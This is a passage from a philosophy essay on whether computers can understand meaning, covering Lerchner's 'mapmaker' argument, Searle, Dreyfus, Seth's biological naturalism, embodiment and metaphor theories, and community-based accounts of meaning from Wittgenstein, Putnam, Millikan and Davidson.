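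Bishop and Nasuto reply that if two different devices can share a causal organization, the organization isn't identical to either device. It is an abstract type, and they think someone has to decide which devices belong to it. They raise the same problem for the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who suggests that natural selection can fix what a brain mechanism computes. They answer that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, but the same mechanism supports several computational descriptions, depending on how one groups its states. Their argument about selection is better than their argument about abstract types, because the fact that a type is abstract doesn't show that it depends on an observer. Roundness is also an abstract type that many objects share, but planets were round before anyone classified them.

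The dispute also affects brain science. David Marr modelled an early stage of vision with an operation that smooths an image and then finds where its brightness changes sharply. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, a post on The Brains Blog, accuses the philosopher Frances Egan of confusing this kind of model with the visual system it describes. Egan denies this and says the model is true if the visual system has the properties the model gives it. A companion post by the same writer, *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, accepts computational models as a legitimate way to study brains but doubts that neural systems literally compute. If that doubt is right, it counts against the idea that brains produce understanding by computing, as well as the idea that computers do.

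### The mapmaker

Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that limiting the mappings only hides the interpreter. His argument starts from the view that concepts are physical states of creatures that have had experiences. To form the concept of red, he says, an animal has to see many red things and keep what those experiences have in common. A clustering program can find the average of the reddish images among thousands of photographs, but Lerchner regards that average as only a position in a space of numbers. The program has no experience of red to connect the images, so in his view the average isn't a concept that anybody has.

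He then asks where to find the mapping *f*, which connects a voltage in the machine to a concept such as "red". If concepts exist only in creatures with experience, *f* can't be inside the machine and must belong to whoever interprets the machine. He calls this interpreter the "mapmaker" because "observer" sounds too passive to him. The mapmaker is a whole living organism, not a little reader inside its head.

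An engineer might object that a digital circuit already has separate states. Lerchner agrees that a transistor settles at 5 volts and resists small disturbances without anyone's help, and he calls this discretization. He distinguishes it from alphabetization, in which a mapmaker treats a whole range of voltages as the symbol "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner says that supposing the 1s and 0s were in the circuit all along is a case of Husserl's surreptitious substitution.

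This leads him to reverse the usual order of explanation. Functionalists, as he describes them, believe that

physics → computation → consciousness

Lerchner replaces this with

physics → consciousness → concepts → computation

Some physical systems have experiences, form concepts from them, assign symbols to those concepts, and build machines to manipulate the symbols. If computation needs a conscious interpreter before it can exist, it can't be what produces consciousness. Adding computing power doesn't change this, and neither does replacing rule-based programs with neural networks, because the networks run on floating-point numbers, which are also symbols from a finite list.

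To show that physics alone doesn't determine the computation, he describes a device that steps through a series of voltages. He says that one key for interpreting the voltages gives a melody, while others give the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or noise. A diagram in the paper uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three Gs and an E flat. Suppose the device produces 3 volts three times and then 2 volts. A fixed key always gives the same voltage the same meaning, so it can produce G, G, G, E flat, or three equal share prices followed by a different one. It can't produce the melody backwards, E flat, G, G, G, because the first two notes differ but the first two voltages are the same.

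Lerchner could reply that the device also has an internal counter, so that its complete state differs at each step. The backwards key is then possible, but only as a list of the note for each step. The list contains the whole melody, and the device contributes only the passing of time, like the stone with the traffic lights. The share prices are a better example for him, because a fixed key can turn the melody into prices. But prices and notes are things outside the device that its states might stand for, and the pattern of three equal states followed by a different one is the same in both cases.

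### Sensors and motors

A machine that dealt with the world directly might still need a mapmaker. Searle had already considered such a case by imagining himself inside a robot with a television camera and moving legs. The camera only gave him more symbols, and he didn't know that they came from a camera or that the symbols he sent out moved the legs.

Lerchner divides such a robot's activity into three stages. In the first, a sensor turns something physical, such as heat, into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. The program works only in the second stage, where it manipulates these numbers, whose meaning comes from the people who calibrated the converter. In the third, motors turn the results into movement. Lerchner uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that manipulating the numbers could produce a subject of experience. He compares the robot to a weather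 model that receives live instrument readings but is still not the atmosphere.

Lerchner concedes that sensors and motors can solve the part of the symbol grounding problem that concerns reference. A robot that finds the salt shaker with a probe may have a real link between its symbol and salt. But he denies that the salt thereby means anything *to* the robot. So his argument doesn't show that a machine's words can't refer to things, even if everything else in it is right.

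### Replies to the argument from the mapmaker

Lerchner's definition of concepts is the easiest part of his argument to attack. Alex Bogdan, quoted in *Computation Enables Action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if having a real concept requires conscious experience from the start, then Lerchner "risks deciding the issue by definition". A functionalist could define a concept as an ability to sort things and draw conclusions about them, and then a program might have one. Lerchner answers, as he does about clustering, that a statistical grouping belongs to no subject. But the argument was supposed to settle whether a program could be a subject, and this answer assumes that it couldn't.

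Bishop and Nasuto use work by Ganesh to argue that functionalism is circular too. Nobody has observed a conscious machine without relying on a theory about which machines are conscious, so functionalists have also assumed their conclusion that the right computation is enough. This is a good reason not to be confident in functionalism, but it doesn't save Lerchner's argument. He claims to have proved that computation can't produce experience, so an opponent only has to show that the proof fails.

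A second problem concerns alphabetization. Lerchner says that the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation because a mapmaker treats them alike. But the next gate in the circuit also responds to both in the same way. It responds one way to low voltages and another way to high ones, and would continue to do so even if everyone who understood it were dead. The designer chose the threshold, but once the chip is made, the threshold is a physical property of the chip. What the high voltage stands for, such as "true", "red" or a debt of one pound, still depends on people.

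If computation is defined by form alone, it doesn't matter that the meanings of symbols depend on an interpreter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which sets out the position that Kanai and Ma build on, grants that the meanings people assign to symbols depend on those people. It adds that anyone who reserves the word "computation" for interpreted symbols can regard its view as a different theory. To that extent, the dispute is about a word. Lerchner may have shown that interpreted computation needs an interpreter, but functionalists can reply that they were always talking about the organization of the voltages.

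Lerchner's argument about causes is harder to classify as a verbal dispute. He says a logic gate in a computer switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because it "hurts". A nerve cell also fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, usually around −55 millivolts. So if the argument rules out pain in a computer, it also rules out pain in a brain.

Lerchner's paper does suggest a reply. He thinks that pain is made of physical processes in the living body and has effects because those processes do, so the hurting and the change in voltage are not rival causes. But a functionalist can say the same about a chip, where the pain, if there were any, would consist of the organized activity of the circuits. Lerchner answers that the chip would then be conscious because of its material, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because a chip running one program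 goes through different voltages from a chip running another, and that is a physical difference. Similarly, an arch stands because of how its stones fit together, whether they are limestone or granite, even though only the stones have weight.

Lerchner gives a stronger reason for caution when he discusses replacing neurons. Chalmers imagined a surgeon swapping a person's neurons one at a time for silicon chips that send and receive the same signals. He found it implausible that the person's experience would fade while their behavior stayed the same. Lerchner compares this with an artificial heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release hormones as a real heart does, and patients often have subtle problems as a result. Neurons likewise do much more than fire, since they are living cells in a chemical network. This is a fair objection to the idea that copying a neuron's electrical signals copies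 everything that matters, but a functionalist could reply that the chip should reproduce the chemical effects too. Whether any chip could be good enough depends partly on whether consciousness requires the processes that keep an organism alive, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects.

### Storms and calculators

Searle wrote that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. Lerchner adds the example of a graphics processor that models photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. He calls this simulation and distinguishes it from instantiation, in which the physical process actually takes place.

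However, some simulations do what they simulate. For example, a phone app that simulates a pocket calculator also adds numbers. If someone presses 7, +, 5 and =, it displays 12.

Searle can accept this. He says in the same paper that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities" but understands nothing, not even that "4" means four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter view, that computers only seem to calculate, just as they only seem to understand. On that view, the phone adds only for people who can read its display.

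The strict position has some merit, since nothing in the phone determines that a curved mark on a screen stands for the number two. But the circuits that do the adding depend less on labels than the AND gate did. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns an AND gate into an OR gate, but a standard adding circuit still adds. For one column of a binary sum, this circuit takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, and gives a sum digit and a new carry. If its inputs are high, low and low, its sum wire is high and its carry wire is low. Reading high as 1 gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Reading high as 0 gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which in binary is a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Both readings also give correct sums for every other combination of inputs. The choice of labels still matters, though, because the circuit would no longer add if the labels were swapped on the output wires alone.

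A computer model of a storm is not a storm, because a storm needs moving air and usually water, and the model has neither. Addition only requires that the right answer follow reliably from the numbers, so an abacus can add as well as transistors can. Bishop and Nasuto propose that something instantiates a process only if it is physically the same process. That test gives the right result for storms, but it implies that an abacus and an electronic calculator could not both add. Kanai and Ma argue that calling something a simulation therefore doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A digital simulation of a brain may lack experience if experience depends on the chemistry of cells, but it might have experience if causal organization is what matters. They don't claim to know which is true, and they acknowledge that their main theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions.

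*Computation Enables Action* likens thinking to what a calculator does. Signals in a brain can move a hand towards a coffee cup, and signals in a robot can close a gripper, so processing information can change the world. That is true, but Lerchner never denied that voltages can move a motor. The example shows that a computer can act, but not that acting means anything to it. The writer accepts that inner experience is a separate question.

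Only some of the things people call meaning are like addition, and a word's connections with other words are the most like it. A program that infers "the butter contains salt" from "the butter is salted" has reached the right conclusion by a reliable method, and it is hard to see what a merely simulated version of that inference would lack. Searle would say it lacks understanding, which is a different objection from saying that the conclusion doesn't follow.

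Whether a program's words refer to anything depends on what the program is connected to. A simulated cook in a simulated kitchen has had no contact with salt, so the word "salt" in its program refers to real salt only if the programmers' use of the word connects it to the substance. If the program had a probe in a real kitchen, even Lerchner allows that the word could refer to salt.

Significance is most like the storm if things can go badly only for a creature that has to keep itself alive. A program can track a number called "sodium" and print a request for salt when it falls too low, but no cell will die if nobody responds.

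## The view that meaning needs a living body

Some philosophers think that words matter to people and not to computers because people have to stay alive. This argument from life is one of three that connect meaning with the body. It requires a body that has to keep itself alive, however clumsy it is. The argument from skill requires a body that can move and learn. The argument from metaphor is about where people got their abstract concepts, and requires only that those concepts originally came from somebody's bodily experience. A person could accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

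### Skill and relevance

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who developed Husserl's phenomenology, observed in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that an experienced organist can play a recital on an unfamiliar organ after about an hour's practice, even if its keyboards and stops are laid out differently. An hour seems too short to memorize a plan of the organ. He thought the organist settles into the instrument as people settle into a house.

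Merleau-Ponty also relied on reports about Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury. With his eyes shut, Schneider could take out a handkerchief and blow his nose, but he couldn't bend a finger on command. Merleau-Ponty concluded that a body can deal with a familiar situation without first working out where everything is. The neurologist Georg Goldenberg has since argued that the original reports are unreliable, so the case is weak evidence.

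The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used these ideas against early research on artificial intelligence. When he taught at MIT in the 1960s, students from its AI laboratory told him that they were succeeding where philosophers had failed for two thousand years. Marvin Minsky, the laboratory's head, expected a few million facts to give a computer common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) says the real problem was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. Philosophers call this the frame problem. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a particular context.

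Minsky's solution was to give the program a description, called a frame, of each typical situation. The frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one, such as the cake and the presents. But the program must first recognize that the situation is a birthday party, since a cake with candles could also be in a baker's window. If it needs another frame to tell the difference, it will need yet another to choose that frame, and Dreyfus concluded that this regress never ends.

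Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because their skills change how things look to them. To someone who has lived in a city for years, the correct turn looks like the way home, so they don't consult a list of facts about its streets. Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's term "intentional arc" for this loop, in which experience changes what a person notices and what they notice guides their next action.

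A robot with wheels and sensors does not necessarily have such a loop. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal map. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He thought humans experience a world organized around their bodies' needs and interests, and the robots had no needs or interests.

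### What became of Dreyfus's predictions

Masi repeats the common story that Dreyfus said computers would never master chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, found that he had been more careful. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960. Journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, and added that MacHack beat Dreyfus himself in 1967. Dreyfus also wrote in the report that a computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and rules are explicit, which covers chess. But he listed chess among the "uncomputable games", so the story has some basis in what he wrote.

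The game of nim shows what he had in mind. Players take turns to remove matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer could search every possible sequence of moves, but it doesn't have to. It can write the rows in binary and combine them with exclusive-or, column by column. For rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches this gives

011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010

A player who always leaves a total of 000 will win. Here that means taking two matches from the row of three, which leaves 001 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 000.

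Chess has no known rule like this, and by one estimate there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many to search. Programmers could use rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. But strong players know when to break these rules, and Dreyfus thought they could never write that knowledge down, because it is how the board looks to them after thousands of hours of practice.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched enormous numbers of positions, but it also stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that had worked in them. Martin and Williams point out that Dreyfus had overlooked the possibility that a machine could use experts' judgment without anyone having to turn it into rules. They see a similarity with programs like ChatGPT. DeepMind's AlphaZero later did without experts' judgment, reaching superhuman strength at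 chess in 2017 by playing against itself rather than learning from human games.

Another of Dreyfus's predictions was plainly wrong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft rebuttal, Seymour Papert of MIT says Dreyfus claimed that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert answered that this was a routine engineering question, and robot arms now play table tennis against people.

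Dreyfus was largely right about the research he was attacking, since lists of facts and frames did not produce common sense. But a language model will suggest taking a present to a child's birthday party, and nobody wrote a birthday frame for it. The model still works by rules, because every step is arithmetic, but none of those rules is about presents. His argument shows at most that people can't write down rules for what is relevant, which leaves open whether something without a skilled body can do without them. He could reply that the model's sense of relevance comes from the people who wrote its training text, and that nothing at the party is relevant to the model itself, but that reply depends more on needs and interests than on skill.

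### Sugar and the bacterium

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that creatures, through their own activity, make some things in the world relevant and leave the rest as background, rather than simply registering a world that already has meaning. They called this enaction.

One of their simplest examples was a computer simulation. A ring of cells, each either 0 or 1, drifts through a random soup of 0s and 1s. Under one choice of rules, an odd number of encounters at the same cell changes the ring's pattern, but an even number leaves it as it was. Nothing in the soup distinguishes odd sequences from even ones, so the ring's own organization makes the odd ones relevant to it.

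In later work, especially *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson put more weight on an organism's need to stay alive. His main example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Escherichia coli*, for instance, swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. It compares the current concentration of certain chemicals with that of a few seconds earlier. If a chemical that attracts it is increasing, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the source.

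A chemist can describe the sugar's structure and solubility without mentioning bacteria, but the sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism needs fuel. Thompson uses the term "sense-making" for the way an organism's need to stay alive gives its surroundings a value. The simulated ring has no such need, so no sequence of 0s and 1s is good or bad for it.

Petrol is also fuel only in relation to an engine, but a car with an empty tank can sit in a garage for a year and start again when someone fills it. A bacterium uses sugar to rebuild the parts that take in sugar, so if the process stops for long enough, it dies. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Thompson follows here, wrote that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

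Experiments on bacteria raise a slight difficulty for this account. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that mutant bacteria unable to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, and that normal bacteria swam towards some similar chemicals they couldn't use. Their receptors guided them whether or not they could use the chemical, so it is hard to say that a bacterium detects sugar *as* food. Thompson can answer that a bacterium swimming towards a useless chemical is making a mistake, and that its metabolism explains why this is a mistake.

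If this is right, significance may not require feeling. Things can go badly for a bacterium because it can starve, though few people think it minds. But a bacterium has no words, and being able to starve doesn't teach anyone a language. A traveller who can't read the menu won't understand it better by getting hungrier. At best, metabolism explains how anything could matter to a creature, but not how a word comes to be about one thing rather than another.

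In a 1979 paper on programs that process text, John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He recognized that readers need a lot of ordinary knowledge. If someone leaves a raincoat in the bathtub because "it" is still wet, for example, a reader has to work out that "it" is probably the raincoat. Language models now handle such sentences easily. But Haugeland thought stories also involve matters such as guilt, folly and self-respect, and that only a being that cares about who it is can understand them.

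Haugeland's requirement differs from Thompson's, although people often quote this remark in support of Thompson's view. Caring may have begun with metabolism, but the readers Haugeland describes also need a sense of themselves. A bacterium that keeps itself alive has no self-respect to lose, and someone who risks death to keep a promise cares about something other than survival.

### Seth on consciousness and life

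The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed probably the most detailed recent case for connecting the mind with life. His view, which he calls biological naturalism after Searle, is that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He mentions the possibility that genuine understanding needs a body only in a footnote. His case applies to meaning only if meaning requires consciousness, as Masi believes.

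*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) starts from the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals, compares the predictions with what arrives, and corrects the guess to reduce the error. Seth thinks that what we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control the body rather than to find out what is there. When someone stands up, for example, blood pressure has to rise briefly or the person may faint. Seth thinks this explains why emotions, which reflect how well the body is doing, feel good or bad in a way that seeing a cup usually doesn't.

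He then extends the idea to single cells through the free energy principle, a theory about how organisms hold off disorder. It concerns a quantity *F*, which in its standard form is

*F* = *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *s*)] − ln *p*(*s*) ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

*s* is a sensory signal and *x* stands for its possible causes. The first term measures how far the brain's guess *q* is from the best guess available under the brain's own model, and it is never negative. The second term measures how surprising the signal is. A body temperature of 41 °C is far more surprising than one of 37 °C, because living people are rarely that hot. An organism can reduce *F* by improving its guess or by acting, for example by sweating. Seth suggests that predicting well and staying alive are therefore closely related, and perhaps physically the same process, though he says researchers dispute this.

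The formula alone doesn't distinguish living things from computers, because engineers also train language models by reducing the average of −ln *p*(*s*), with the next piece of text as *s*. Seth needs the further claim that in an organism this process can't be separated from the material that carries it out. In support, he mentions research by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire to prevent damaging waste from building up, so their signals also help maintain them. He concludes that a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds.

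In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen Prize essay competition, Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. His simplest reason for taking it seriously is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, because all those things are also made of carbon compounds, which he doesn't think consciousness requires.

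The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects several replies to Seth's paper. Leonard Dung points out that Seth needs to identify a feature that only living things can have and give a reason to think that consciousness depends on it. Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimize free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. This doesn't refute Seth, who claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. But his argument lacks enough evidence, because the processes he describes continue much as before when people lose consciousness.

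### Metaphor and number

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson observed how often people describe abstract things in physical terms. Prices rise, debaters attack a position, and a friendly person is warm. Their claim, which doesn't depend on skill or survival, is that these metaphors shape thinking as well as speech. They trace many of the metaphors to experiences that occur together. The level in a glass rises as someone pours in more water, so a child learns to associate "more" with "up". A child in a parent's arms feels warmth and affection at the same time.

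In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez extended this to arithmetic. They argued that people understand numbers partly through gathering objects into collections and partly through moving along a line.

| Arithmetic | Collecting objects | Moving along a line |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The size of a collection | A point on the line |
| Adding | Putting collections together | Moving further from the start |
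| Subtracting | Taking objects away | Moving back towards the start |
| Zero | No collection at all | The starting point |
| A negative number | None | A point behind the start |

On this account, the laws of arithmetic begin as facts about collections and movements. Pushing two pebbles into a pile of three makes the same pile as pushing three into a pile of two, so 3 + 2 = 2 + 3. Nobody can take five pebbles from a pile of three, but a walker three steps ahead of the start can take five steps back and end up two steps behind the start, at −2.

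Movement can even explain *i*, a number that isn't on the number line. Multiplying by −1 sends every number to the opposite side of zero, which is the same as a half-turn. Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, so if multiplying by *i* is a quarter-turn, then *i* × *i* = −1. Mathematicians had distrusted this number for centuries, and pictures like this helped them accept it.

If Lakoff and Núñez are right, mathematics is as much a product of bodies as a love song is, and the usual contrast between mathematics and experience is misleading. Critics of computers tend to draw that contrast by grouping mathematics with machines. Husserl also traced geometry to the work of carpenters and surveyors, but he thought it had left that work behind. Lakoff and Núñez think the bodily source is still part of what mathematical ideas mean.

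Frege objected to this kind of explanation in 1884. John Stuart Mill had based arithmetic on experience with things like pebbles, and Frege replied that, on this view, 2 + 1 would not be 3 if everything in the world were nailed down so that nothing could be moved. He warned against mistaking an account of how an idea arises for a definition of it. The word "salary", for example, comes from the Latin word for salt, but an employee can understand a payslip without knowing this.

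The example of arithmetic supports Frege. Piling up pebbles and walking along a path are very different experiences, yet both give 5 for 3 + 2. They share a structure that a calculator can follow without having either experience. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that the calculator has no concept of number, and that people can grasp the structure only through some bodily picture. People may need such a picture, but it doesn't follow that the picture is part of what "five" means, or that nothing else could grasp the structure in another way. Psychologists have tested whether people who lack an experience also lack the meaning of words for it, in studies of movement and blindness.

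### Intelligence without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that symbols need grounding, a connection to something outside themselves, but deny that this requires a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, being able to predict, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. The other three need an environment that responds consistently to what the system does, but that environment could be entirely digital.

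They imagine a language model on a server that has to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work online, perhaps fixing code or selling small programs, and sees which earns most. A human helper sets the goal, transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but all the ideas come from the model. Such a model could learn what causes what by acting and seeing the results. The example is a good answer to the view that only a moving body can learn this way.

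Ma and Narayanan have a weaker answer to the argument from life. They describe survival as just a difficult, long-running goal that another sufficiently complex goal could replace. But survival isn't a goal for an organism in the way the earnings target is for the program, because an organism that fails to survive has no further goals, whereas someone can give the program a new target if it misses the first. They also assume that energy and computing power are practically free, which removes the pressure that Thompson and Seth think makes things matter.

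Ma and Narayanan could fairly answer that they were defining intelligence, not significance. They say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. Haugeland could agree and still say that the algorithm doesn't give a damn. The disagreement is then about whether understanding a word requires caring or only intelligence, and Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence can't settle that.

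### Machines that maintain themselves

A machine could also have needs. Some robot vacuum cleaners return to the charger when the battery runs low, but this is a very weak form of self-maintenance, because one that runs flat can be recharged a week later and work as before. A robot that repaired its own joints with spare parts would be closer to an animal, and one that also made the parts and the tools for making them would be closer still. Seth allows that robots could really regulate their own energy and structure, but says they would still not be autopoietic. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Eric Schwitzgebel replies that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. The claim about desktop computers depends on a very broad definition of autopoiesis, since no desktop computer makes its own processor,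 but the claim about robots is harder to dismiss.

Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks this puts Seth in a difficult position. If engineers can build the features that supposedly make living things special, a machine with those features should count as alive. If Seth instead keeps choosing features that machines still lack, he will have to change his definition each time engineers succeed. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no single formal description fits everything that can have a given experience, such as pain. That would avoid the problem, but it would make biological naturalism a claim about the limits of mathematics rather than about biology.

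Seth could accept the first option, since he already says that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense. His view would then rule out today's computers without ruling out machines in general. Lerchner objects that people supply the meaning of the numbers a robot's sensors produce, but this objection would have less force against a machine that survives only if it responds to those numbers correctly. A functionalist could accept such a machine too, but would credit its organization, while Seth would credit the material that keeps rebuilding itself.

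What mattered to the machine might still be very different from what matters to people. It might need electricity and lubricant, and if it were made of steel, salt could corrode its joints. It could have good reasons to care about salt and still not understand why a host offers a guest bread and salt.

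## The view that meaning and art need a shared history

Some philosophers think that words mean what they do because a community has used them in settled ways for a long time. In much the same way, a guest who accepts bread and salt takes part in an old custom that neither hunger nor taste explains. Several philosophers of art make a similar claim about paintings and poems. The view causes trouble for both sides of the argument about computers, because a program hasn't grown up or lived in a community, but if it learned from a community's writing, it does have a connection with that community's past.

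### Use and forms of life

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a builder and an assistant whose language has only the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out "slab", the assistant brings him one. A stranger who knew only that "slab" stands for a flat piece of stone wouldn't know to bring one until he had also learned the job. Wittgenstein thought that the meaning of most words is their use, and that their use belongs to a "form of life", a set of shared activities such as building, thanking people or telling jokes.

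Wittgenstein denied that private experience could give words their meaning. Suppose everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle", and nobody can see into anyone else's box. One person might have an insect, another a coin and another nothing at all, yet the word could still have a place in their conversations. What was in the boxes would be irrelevant to the word's meaning. Wittgenstein was thinking of words like "pain". Children cry when they fall over, and adults comfort them and teach them the word without anybody comparing sensations. He didn't deny that people feel pain, so his argument doesn't help to show that a machine could feel it.

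A shared practice also explains how a speaker can be wrong. In another of his examples, a teacher trains a pupil to count up in twos. The pupil does well as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. He insists that he is going on as before, and his answers do fit a rule:

*f*(*n*) = 2*n* if *n* ≤ 500, and *f*(*n*) = 4*n* − 1000 if *n* > 500

No finite list of examples excludes this rule. A formula in the pupil's head wouldn't exclude it either, since he could apply the formula oddly. Wittgenstein answers that the pupil is wrong by the standards of a practice in which people train and correct one another. Critics find it strange that 1000 + 2 would depend on human customs. A defender can reply that customs determine only what people mean by "+ 2", and that given this meaning, the sum is 1002.

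### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, roughly a large tree that loses its leaves. But he would have been wrong to call an elm a beech, so his word "beech" must already have referred to beeches. He explained this by a division of labour in which botanists and foresters can tell the trees apart and everyone else defers to them.

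What a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on experts. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker and her twin would have had the same beliefs about the liquid and the same sensations when drinking it, but her word "water" referred to H₂O and her twin's referred to XYZ.

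Burge made the corresponding point about communities in the second half of his story about the man who is wrong about arthritis. He imagined the same man, with the same body and aches, in a community whose doctors also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. There the man could be right to say that he has arthritis in his thigh, even though the only difference is how the people around him use the word.

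This position, called externalism about meaning, is most convincing about what words refer to. The two water drinkers' words refer to different liquids but still have a lot in common, since both people would reach for a glass when thirsty. Externalism also weakens a common complaint about computers, because if sensations don't determine what a person's word "water" refers to, lacking them isn't enough to show that a program's word refers to nothing.

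### Giving and asking for reasons

Members of a community of speakers defer to its experts, but they also hold one another to what they say. The American philosopher Robert Brandom argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that people take on commitments when they make claims, and that their listeners keep track of those commitments. Someone who says that the butter is salted is committed to the claim that it contains salt. She can't consistently offer it to a friend as salt-free, and she should have an answer if he asks how she knows. Brandom contrasts people with a parrot that reliably squawks "red" at red things. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it doesn't understand what follows from calling something red and can't give a reason for saying so.

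Brandom's account makes Wittgenstein's idea of use more exact and sets a higher standard for machines. Unlike the parrot, current language models can draw the inference about butter and produce reasons on request. It is harder to say whether they commit themselves to anything by doing so.

### A body without a past

Ruth Millikan also bases meaning on history, but the history can be biological. Beavers slap their tails on the water when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. On her account, the slap means danger because slapping and diving helped earlier beavers survive when there really was danger, which is why beavers still do it. A beaver that slaps at a floating branch has made a mistake, even if such mistakes are common. Millikan's account relies on what helped an organism's ancestors, unlike Thompson's idea of sense-making, which relies on what the organism needs now.

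In 1987 Donald Davidson described a hard test case for such theories. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it doesn't recognize the friends, since it has never met them, and that it can't mean anything by "house", since it never learned the word. On Millikan's theory, too, its states have no content, because no history of selection has given them a function.

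Many people find this hard to believe, since the Swampman would pass the salt if somebody asked for it. Karen Neander compared it with a "swampcow", an accidental duplicate of a cow. Biologists who classify animals by descent would have to say that the swampcow isn't a cow, even if it gave milk, so classifying by history can be useful and still give odd results for accidental duplicates. But biologists lose nothing by calling the swampcow something else, while it is much harder to accept that a creature asking for help in perfect English has asked for nothing. The example also doesn't show that felt qualities need a history, since the Swampman might feel a burn from its first second.

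A trained language model is nearly the reverse of the Swampman, because it is nothing like a person inside but does have a past. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The weights have their current values because of how well earlier values predicted text, which makes training a kind of selection. But this selection favours predicting text, including false text, so the model's states may have the function of tracking sentences rather than salt. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) reports a suggestion by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later training on human feedback can supply functions that involve the world. That could work if the people giving feedback check the facts, but they may sometimes reward an answer because it sounds right.

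### Red canvases and a second *Quixote*

In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), Danto imagined an exhibition of red canvases that look identical but differ in meaning. One makes a grim joke about a massacre by showing the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another, by a Danish portraitist, is called *Kierkegaard's Mood*. Two are called *Red Square*, one a Moscow landscape and the other a piece of minimalist geometry, and a fifth is a still life of a red tablecloth. Danto also included a canvas that isn't a work of art, which Giorgione had primed in red but died before he could paint on.

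Danto (1964) argued that what people can accept as art depends on the theories available to them. People who thought that painting should imitate appearances could accept Post-Impressionist pictures only as inept art. He compared this with science, where people may resist facts that threaten an established theory.

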